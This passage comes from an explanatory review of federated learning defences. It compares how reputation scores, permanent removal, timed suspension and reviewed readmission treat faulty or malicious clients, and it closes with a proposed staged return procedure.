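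The model reached 72.6 percent accuracy when 20 percent of clients reversed their updates. FLTrust, which needs a server with its own trusted data, reached 73.1 percent, and the best rival without a central server reached 71.4 percent. Jia and colleagues mostly report single runs and don't claim that such small differences are significant. Choosing clients partly by reputation had a clearer benefit. When 20 percent of candidates were unreliable, 91.9 percent of rounds finished on time, compared with 71.8 percent when the system chose clients at random, and the model was no less accurate.

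### A moving average with a factor of 0.9

Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, designed their reputation for operators of power grids, factories and other infrastructure that jointly train a model to detect network attacks. Every client starts at 1, and the server updates its reputation as follows:

new reputation = 0.9 × old reputation + 0.1 × round score

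The round score measures how closely the direction of the client's update matches the trimmed mean of all updates. The server halves the score if the update is more than three times, or less than a tenth, of the median size. This is meant as a penalty, but it raises a negative score. An attacker with a reputation of 1 that reverses its update and scores −0.8 falls to 0.82. If it also makes the update four times larger, its score is halved to −0.4 and its reputation falls only to 0.86. The server cuts every update to at most twice the median size before averaging, so quadrupling an update of median size still roughly doubles its influence.

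The test ran for 100 rounds with 50 clients, 20 of them selected per round. A fifth of the clients were attackers who began to reverse their updates in round 10. Their reputations fell below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients' reputations stayed above 0.85. Around rounds 40 to 50, some attackers sent honest updates and temporarily regained reputation. Rahmati and Rahmati argue that the factor of 0.9 kept this recovery slow.

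The formula alone gives only moderate protection. A client at 0.30 that scores 0.95 in every round would reach 0.50 after four rounds and 0.72 after ten. Client selection slows recovery much more. The server fills 14 of the 20 places with the highest-reputation clients and draws the other six at random from the remaining 36. A client outside the top 14 therefore takes part about once every six rounds and would need about 60 rounds to complete ten good ones. An honest client that falls out of the top 14 faces the same wait.

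The reported scores can't come from the protocol as described. The protocol uses secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, but the server needs each client's update to calculate its round score and apply its weight. Clients also add random noise for privacy before they mask their updates. With the published settings and a network of this size, the noise would be hundreds of times larger than the update. Honest updates would hardly resemble one another, and honest clients could not keep reputations above 0.85. The experiment probably calculated reputations from updates without the mask or the full noise, so it doesn't show that this kind of reputation works with secure aggregation.

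### How quickly to forgive

The table compares how the reputation score changes for a client that starts at 1, has five bad rounds in a row and then behaves well. FLARE's scores follow its recovery rule as the text describes it. For the other two systems, the client is assumed to have a long earlier record, and a bad round counts as 0 and a good one as 1.

| System | Evidence | Score after five bad rounds | Good rounds needed to reach 0.9 |
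|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | consistency, distance and participation | 0.25 | 13 |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | accuracy with and without the update | 0.77 | 16 |
| Rahmati and Rahmati | similarity to the trimmed mean | 0.59 | 14 |

The recovery times are similar, but the attacker has far more influence during the attack under the two systems that average over time, because they lower a score as slowly as they raise it. FLARE lowers scores in larger steps than it raises them, so the server can respond quickly to an attack and still restore trust slowly. FPP raises scores faster than it lowers them, so a client needs only four good rounds to recover from five bad ones.

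Recovery takes longer still when the server selects few clients per round. In a setup like FLARE's, where the server selects ten of 100 clients each round, a client would need about 130 of the 200 rounds to complete 13 good ones. An honest client that was falsely flagged five times early on might spend most of the training with reduced influence.

Unequal steps restrain clients that attack often better than those that attack occasionally. Under FLARE's rule, a client that attacks every second round loses 0.10 every two rounds, so its score falls from 1 to zero in about 20 rounds. With an average, the score would settle around 0.5. A client that attacks every fifth round drops to 0.85 and is back at 1 before its next attack. An average would keep its score near 0.8, which is a slightly stronger penalty.

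Slower forgiveness catches more of these patient attackers but also makes each false flag more expensive. DROP shows this most clearly because its stricter rule excludes a client completely until its score is back at zero. If flags occur at random and independently, and p is a multiple of r, the share of its rounds that a client loses is:

share of rounds lost = (p / r) × f / (1 − f)

Here f is the share of rounds in which the clustering flags the client. If the result is 1 or more, the client is eventually excluded almost all the time.

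| Client | Flagged | Lost if p = r | Lost if p = 3r | Lost if p = 5r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest client, strict test | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Ordinary honest client, looser test | 5% | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| Honest client with unusual data | 16% | 19% | 57% | 95% |
| Attacker active in a fifth of rounds, always detected | 20% | 25% | 75% | almost all |

Slower recovery increases the penalty almost equally for the attacker and the honest client with unusual data. No choice of p and r can separate them, because their records look nearly the same. To tell them apart, the server needs better evidence in each round, or someone must investigate why it keeps flagging the client.

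A moving average spreads the effect of a single false flag over many rounds. If influence is proportional to reputation, a client with a perfect record in OpenCLAW-Nexus loses 5 percent of a round's influence after one bad verdict, then 4.75 percent, then 4.5 percent, and so on, for a total loss of one full round's influence. Changing the factor alters how quickly the losses shrink but not their total. With a factor of 0.9, they start at 10 percent and shrink faster. The total rises if the drop in reputation pushes the client below a cut-off for selection, as it can under the rule that reserves 14 places for the highest reputations.

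A client can recover only if the server keeps evaluating its updates. DROP's server asks excluded clients to train and clusters their updates, but does not use them in the global model. A hospital may accept doing a full round of work without influencing the result for three rounds, but probably not for 60. Rahmati and Rahmati reserve some places for clients chosen at random, which also lets clients with low reputations return, but attackers can return the same way, with a reduced weight.

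## Blocking, suspension and return after review

Some systems remove a flagged client permanently. This saves work and keeps attackers out, but clients flagged by mistake can never return. Other systems let clients return, usually after enough good rounds or on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has found out what went wrong.

### Permanent removal in SafeguardSGD

*Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposed SafeguardSGD for distributed training in which every client sends the server a gradient after each step. The server adds up each client's gradients over time and picks a reference client whose sum is close to more than half of the sums. It permanently removes every client whose sum is too far from the reference client's.

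Adding up each client's gradients over many steps exposes small but steady manipulation. Suppose honest gradients for one parameter vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker shifts its own by 0.3. After one step, the random variation hides the shift. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of a client's sum is only 10, because independent errors partly cancel, while the attacker's shift has grown to 30.

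The ALIE attack in the main experiments used a shift of this relative size. Four of the ten clients training a CIFAR-10 image classifier were attackers. SafeguardSGD removed all four and reached about 92 percent accuracy, the same as training without attackers, while none of the other defences exceeded 34 percent. Attackers who knew the thresholds could stay just below them, but they lowered accuracy only to about 89 percent.

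Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the server never removes an honest client. The proof assumes that all honest clients' gradients are estimates of the same overall gradient. That assumption is realistic in a data centre where machines draw examples from one dataset, but not across hospitals that treat different patients.

In the first section's example, once w has settled at 1.6, the gradients are −4.8 for hospital A, −0.8 for B and 1.2 for C. Weighted by the number of records, they cancel, so w stays there. But over 100 steps, A's gradients add up to 400 less than B's. This gap grows in proportion to the number of steps, just as an attacker's shift does, so watching A for longer only makes it look more suspicious.

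### Readmitting everybody on a schedule

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also describe a method that lets removed clients return. The server readmits all clients at regular intervals and resets their sums to zero. In the experiment, which ran for 140 passes over the training data, the interval was three or six passes, depending on the version of the method. The method is meant for clients that fail temporarily, for example for ten passes, and then recover. A recovered client waits at most one interval to return, and the server then ignores its old gradients when deciding whether to remove it again.

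The attackers return on the same day and can do damage until their sums grow too large again. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested this under the ALIE attack and report that the model still performed well. This is good evidence that regular readmission need not harm the model much when the detector quickly removes attackers again. However, the attackers never stopped attacking, so the experiment doesn't show how a client with a temporary fault fares after its return.

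Readmission also helps hospital A only briefly, because its gradients still differ from the others' and the server would remove it again in every interval.

### How many bad rounds lead to a block

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging* (Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu, 2019) describes Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), in which the server gathers evidence over several rounds before it blocks a client. The server compares the direction of each client's model with that of the combined model and discards the outliers. It also counts each client's good and bad rounds and uses the counts to estimate the chance that the client's next update will be good.

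The estimate of a client's chance of sending a good update starts from a beta distribution with both parameters set to 3, as if the client had already completed three good rounds and three bad ones. Each good round adds 1 to the first parameter, and each bad round adds 1 to the second. The server blocks the client once the distribution gives a probability of more than 95 percent that this chance is at most one half.

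For a new client that sends only bad updates, this certainty rises as follows:

| Bad rounds | Certainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 65.6% |
| 2 | 77.3% |
| 3 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 91.0% |
| 5 | 94.5% |
| 6 | 96.7% |

The formula therefore blocks the client after six bad rounds. Muñoz-González and colleagues give five as the minimum, and in many of their tests the server blocked attackers after an average of exactly five, so their program may count rounds slightly differently. They also print the threshold once as 0.5 instead of 0.95, which must be a mistake because the server would then block a client after its first bad round.

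AFA never gives old evidence less weight, so a client's earlier good rounds delay a block. After ten good rounds, it takes 20 bad rounds in a row to trigger a block, and after 100 good rounds it takes about 125. An attacker can therefore build up a good record before sending bad updates, although the server still discards any update it recognises as bad.

The server will eventually block an honest client with unusual data if it wrongly flags that client in half of its rounds. Because the server repeats the test after every round, a chance run of flags will at some point push the certainty above 95 percent.

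In the experiments, 30 percent of clients were bad. AFA blocked all of them on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-10, it blocked only 20 percent of the clients with noisy images when there were ten clients in total, and 3 percent when there were 100, but the noise hardly affected the model's accuracy. Muñoz-González and colleagues split the data equally among clients and don't report how many honest clients AFA blocked.

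Blocking attackers after five rounds saved an estimated 28.5 percent of the communication between server and clients. A server that keeps testing suspended clients gives up this saving.

### Permanent removal based on loss

Thakur, Guzzo and Fortino (2024), in *Anomalous Client Detection in Federated Learning*, remove clients whose loss is too high compared with the lowest loss in the round:

anomaly score = (1 + client's loss) / (1 + lowest loss)

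If the lowest loss is 0.2, a client with a loss of 0.8 has a score of 1.5. Thakur and colleagues suggest using the average or median score as the threshold. The algorithm removes all clients whose score is above the threshold from all later rounds and has no step for readmitting them.

These thresholds don't work well with permanent removal. Unless all scores are equal, at least one is above the average, so each round would remove at least one client. With the median, ten clients with different losses would be reduced to five, then three, two and one. Thakur and colleagues ran their experiment for ten rounds with ten clients, two of which had altered models. Either threshold would have left a single client by the end, so they presumably used a different one. They report 96 to 99 percent accuracy on MNIST, compared with 86 to 95 percent for federated averaging.

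*Exploration and Exploitation in Federated Learning to Exclude Clients with Poisoned Data* (2022) shows that permanent removal can exclude many clean clients. In its experiment, the server expelled all 160 clients with poisoned data, but also 130 of the 240 with clean data. The paper describes the datasets of those 130 clients as poor compared with the rest, and the remaining 110 clients produced a more accurate model than the baseline did. An operator who wants only high average accuracy might accept that result, but the expelled clients can no longer influence how well the model works for them.

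### One broken sensor under different rules

Suppose a client has ten good rounds, then three bad ones because of a broken sensor, and then only good rounds after a repair. The table compares how the client would return under six rules, and shows what would change if the sensor had been broken for 30 rounds.

The calculation assumes that the client takes part in every round, that the detector flags exactly the faulty rounds, and that no other client causes a flag. For the systems that average over time, a good round counts as 1 and a bad one as 0.

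| Rule | Score before and after three bad rounds | Return after three bad rounds | Return after 30 bad rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FL-LTD, M = 5 | – | full weight in the fifth good round | the same |
| FPP | 1 → 0.61 | 1 after three good rounds | 1 after 27 |
| Rahmati and Rahmati | 1 → 0.73 | 0.9 after ten | 0.9 after 22 |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus | 0.94 → 0.69 | 0.9 after 15 | 0.9 after 41 |
| AFA | 0.81 → 0.68 | 0.81 after 13 | blocked during the fault |
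| SafeguardSGD, basic version | – | never, if removed | never |

FL-LTD's result depends on which changes in the loss exceed its threshold. If the drop back to a normal loss also triggers a flag, the client regains its full weight in the sixth good round instead of the fifth. If only the first jump triggers a flag, the penalty starts running out during the fault, and the client regains its full weight in the third good round. Bhaskar and colleagues don't give a value for M, so M = 5 is only an example.

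FPP is the quickest to forgive, although the reputation that Assumpcao and Villas use affects only how often the server selects the client.

SafeguardSGD may not remove a client after three bad steps. With the threshold used in the proof, it never would, because a client's sum can't move far enough in so few steps. In the experiments, Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead chose the thresholds after a trial run on an honest client.

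The last column shows a weakness of the score-based rules. A client whose sensor was broken for 30 rounds waits much longer to return than one whose sensor was broken for three, even if both have had the same repair. The length of a fault is useful evidence against a suspected attacker, but for a broken sensor it mostly reflects how long somebody took to notice. FL-LTD treats both faults alike only because it ignores everything before the last flag, so it would let an attacker return just as quickly.

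### Timed suspension in FairEquityFL

*FairEquityFL* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) suspends a client for a fixed number of rounds after accuracy drops by a large amount or the loss starts to improve much more slowly. The system trains a model across connected vehicles and is mainly meant to give every vehicle a fair chance to take part.

Islam and colleagues don't clearly say whose accuracy the server checks. In their example, the server suspends a client after selecting it in a certain number of rounds where accuracy fell by more than the threshold. This suggests that the server tests the global model. If so, the server can suspend an honest vehicle for training alongside a faulty one, as under FPP. But other passages describe sudden changes in the client's own performance.

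The suspension can also conflict with the rules for fair selection. After taking part in a round, a client must sit out a minimum number of rounds. If this minimum is five, a three-round suspension has no effect. The server also automatically selects clients that it has passed over for too long. If that limit is 20 rounds, the printed algorithm could bring back a client in the middle of a 30-round suspension, because it never checks whether a client is suspended. The actual program may include this check. Even then, the server would give priority to a client returning from a long suspension, without testing whether its problem had gone away.

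In simulations on FEMNIST, FairEquityFL reached 70.9 percent accuracy, compared with 57.7 to 67.3 percent for four other systems, and it spread participation more evenly. Islam and colleagues don't report results for a version without suspensions, so the fairer selection could explain the whole gain.

Islam and colleagues tested the suspension rule by checking that the system flagged clients whose readings crossed the threshold. This shows that the program follows its rule, but not that the flagged clients were faulty or hostile. The paper gives no miss rate, false flag rate, threshold or length of suspension. Islam and colleagues write that further research must establish whether suspended clients are malicious.

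*A Taxonomy and Resolution Strategy for Client-Level Disagreements in Federated Learning* (2026) calls such an exclusion temporary, because it expires after a set number of rounds. An indefinite exclusion lasts until somebody revokes it. An expiry date prevents an honest client from staying excluded because nobody remembered to readmit it, but it also readmits a client with a broken sensor even if nobody has repaired it. An indefinite exclusion avoids this but requires somebody to review the case.

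### What a review can examine

A review should first establish whether the sudden change persists. Suppose a model that was 90 percent accurate scores 85 percent on 100 examples. The drop could easily be chance. If the model's true accuracy were still 90 percent, a second test on 400 new examples would give 85 percent or less only about once in 1,000 tries. A repeated low score is therefore unlikely to be noise, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a broken sensor or a lasting change in the client's data.

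The reviewer can then check whether other clients had the same jump. If every client's loss rose, the global model or a seasonal change is a more likely cause than any one client. If only the hospitals with a certain scanner were affected, a software update may be the cause. But a shared jump doesn't prove that the clients are innocent, because several attackers can act at the same time.

Records of device and data changes can explain a jump in accuracy or loss at a single client. A hospital could report a new scanner, a new ward or a change in how its doctors label images. It can also share summaries, such as how common each diagnosis is, without sharing patient records. Because the client supplies this information, an attacker can report a change that never happened, but somebody can check the report if the clients are known organisations.

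*FedDebug* (2023), a tool for finding faults in federated learning, runs the same randomly chosen input through every client's model to find one that behaves differently. The developer can then go back to an earlier round and recompute the global model without the faulty client's updates. By default, FedDebug bars that client from further training, but the developer can review the exclusion and include the client again, using their own criteria.

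### Testing updates without using them

If the server stops requesting updates from a suspended client, the reviewer can still study old records and ask the client what happened, but can't see whether its training works again. SafeguardSGD and AFA have this problem because neither requests anything from removed clients.

The server can keep sending a suspended client the global model and ask it to train as usual. The server then tests the returned update but leaves it out of the average. Syros and colleagues already cluster excluded clients' updates in DROP, and the server could also use the accuracy test that Jia and colleagues designed for OpenCLAW-Nexus.

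A single test can give the wrong result, so the server should require several. Younesi and colleagues found that, once FLARE's model had settled, 95 percent of honest updates had a similarity score above 0.85. Suppose a suspended client must exceed that score in at least four of five tests. If the tests are independent, an honest client passes the review 98 percent of the time. A faulty client with a 10 percent chance of passing each test passes about one review in 2,000.

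A review that repeats the same test works less well for honest clients with unusual data. If such a client passes a single test half the time, it fails the review about four times in five. The server needs a different test for this client rather than more repetitions of the same one.

An attacker can pass the review by training honestly until the suspension ends. The server could make this harder by not announcing the suspension, because a suspended client receives the same model and does the same work as an active one. In a small group, however, the client may notice that its updates no longer affect the global model. Secrecy also harms honest clients. For example, a hospital that doesn't know its updates were flagged won't check its scanner for faults.

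Under ordinary secure aggregation, a suspended client would have to send its update separately, without the protocol's protection. If several clients were suspended, they could mask their updates among themselves, and the server could test the sum. A good result would support returning the whole group, but a bad one wouldn't show which client was responsible.

### Hospitals that stay in training

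*Dynamic Trust-Aware Federated Aggregation for Privacy-Aware Multicentric Healthcare AI* (Badidi and Elharrouss, 2026) describes DTAFA, a system that avoids excluding hospitals after short-lived failures. DTAFA gives each hospital a trust score based on three measurements: how well the direction of its update agrees with the median update (65 percent), how steady the size of its updates is (20 percent), and how closely its mix of labels matches the overall mix (15 percent). In each round, the new trust score is the average of the old score and the latest combined measurement.

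This lets a client's score recover quickly. If good rounds counted as 1 and bad ones as 0, three bad rounds would lower a score from 1 to 0.125, and four good ones would bring it back above 0.9. Real measurements are less extreme, so actual scores would move less.

The server multiplies a hospital's weight by its trust score and by a factor between 0.1 and 1 for the direction of its current update. A hospital's influence therefore falls sharply in a bad round without a formal suspension. Hospitals with low trust can still be selected, so a hospital can return without anybody deciding to readmit it. The server keeps a log of trust scores, which a person could use in a review, but Badidi and Elharrouss don't describe how such a review would work.

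The chance of selection also depends on computing power, which can outweigh trust. At the end of a test on CIFAR-10 images with 30 percent attackers, the average trust score was 0.64 for honest clients and 0.54 for attackers. With the published settings, if both had already taken part six times, an attacker with average computing power would be about 20 percent more likely to be selected than an honest client with the weakest computer.

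Measuring label mix also penalises hospitals whose mix is unusual. Badidi and Elharrouss write that legitimate differences can lower this part of the score but not reduce it to zero. With their settings, however, a client that has only one of ten equally common classes gets zero, which lowers its trust by up to 0.15 even if its data has not changed. In a review, the label mix would be more useful for explaining a sudden jump than as a standing penalty.

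The experiments used 100 simulated clients with image and text data instead of medical records. With 30 percent of clients sending reversed and enlarged updates, DTAFA reached 33.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 30.0 percent for the median and 5.4 percent for federated averaging. Without attackers, DTAFA reached 38.9 percent, which is low because the model was very simple. When 20 percent of clients were attackers, removing the selection policy lowered accuracy only from 36.0 to 34.9 percent.

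In the experiments, the attackers never stopped, and no client had a fault that was later repaired. The results show that DTAFA can limit persistent attackers, but only its formulas support its advantage for hospitals with short-lived failures.

### A staged return

The parts described above can be combined into a five-stage procedure. This procedure is a synthesis, not a published policy, and the numbers are illustrative.

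1. **Watch.** After a first flag, the client stays in training at full weight. The server limits the size of its updates and repeats the test on new examples.
2. **Suspend.** After a second flag within five of the client's rounds, the server sets its weight to zero but keeps asking for updates. It tells the client what it has found and sets a date for the review.
3. **Review.** The operator checks whether the jump persists, whether other clients had it, and whether the client's devices or data have changed. The client must also pass three tests in a row with updates that the server doesn't use.
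4. **Partial weight.** The client returns with a weight of 0.25, then 0.5 and 0.75 in the next two rounds. The limit on the size of its updates still applies.
5. **Full return.** The client regains its full weight. The server keeps the old flags on record for another 20 rounds, and a new flag in that time leads straight to suspension.

Under this procedure, the client with the broken sensor would enter the watch stage in round 11 and be suspended in round 12. One faulty update would enter the model at full weight, in round 11. After the repair, the client would pass its tests in rounds 14 to 16, return with partial weight in round 17, and regain full weight in round 20, the seventh good round. This assumes the operator finishes the other checks in the meantime. A client whose sensor had been broken for 30 rounds would also regain full weight in the seventh good round, because the tests begin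 after the repair.

A hospital with a new ward needs a different outcome because its loss may stay high and its updates may fail a test designed for the old patients. If the review confirms the new ward, the operator should test the updates on suitable data and compare the hospital's later readings with its new level. Otherwise, the server would keep suspending the hospital for the same change.

If the review confirms an attack, or the client fails repeatedly and nobody can explain why, the operator can exclude it indefinitely. This exclusion should still be reversible if new evidence appears.

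The watch stage is risky when a single update can plant a backdoor. An attacker could send a malicious update, behave normally until the flag expires, and then send another. An operator who considers this likely could suspend clients after their first flag, but this would also suspend many more honest clients.

Existing systems each cover part of the procedure. FairEquityFL has timed suspensions, DROP examines updates that it doesn't use, FLARE gives suspicious clients partial weight, and FedDebug leaves readmission to a person. Younesi and colleagues plot how the reputation of honest clients with noisy updates falls and recovers, but their system has no review. None of these papers reports an experiment that follows a client through a fault, a repair, a review and a return, or compares different lengths of suspension. An operator would therefore have to choose the thresholds and waiting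 times by testing them on faults and data changes typical of the project.
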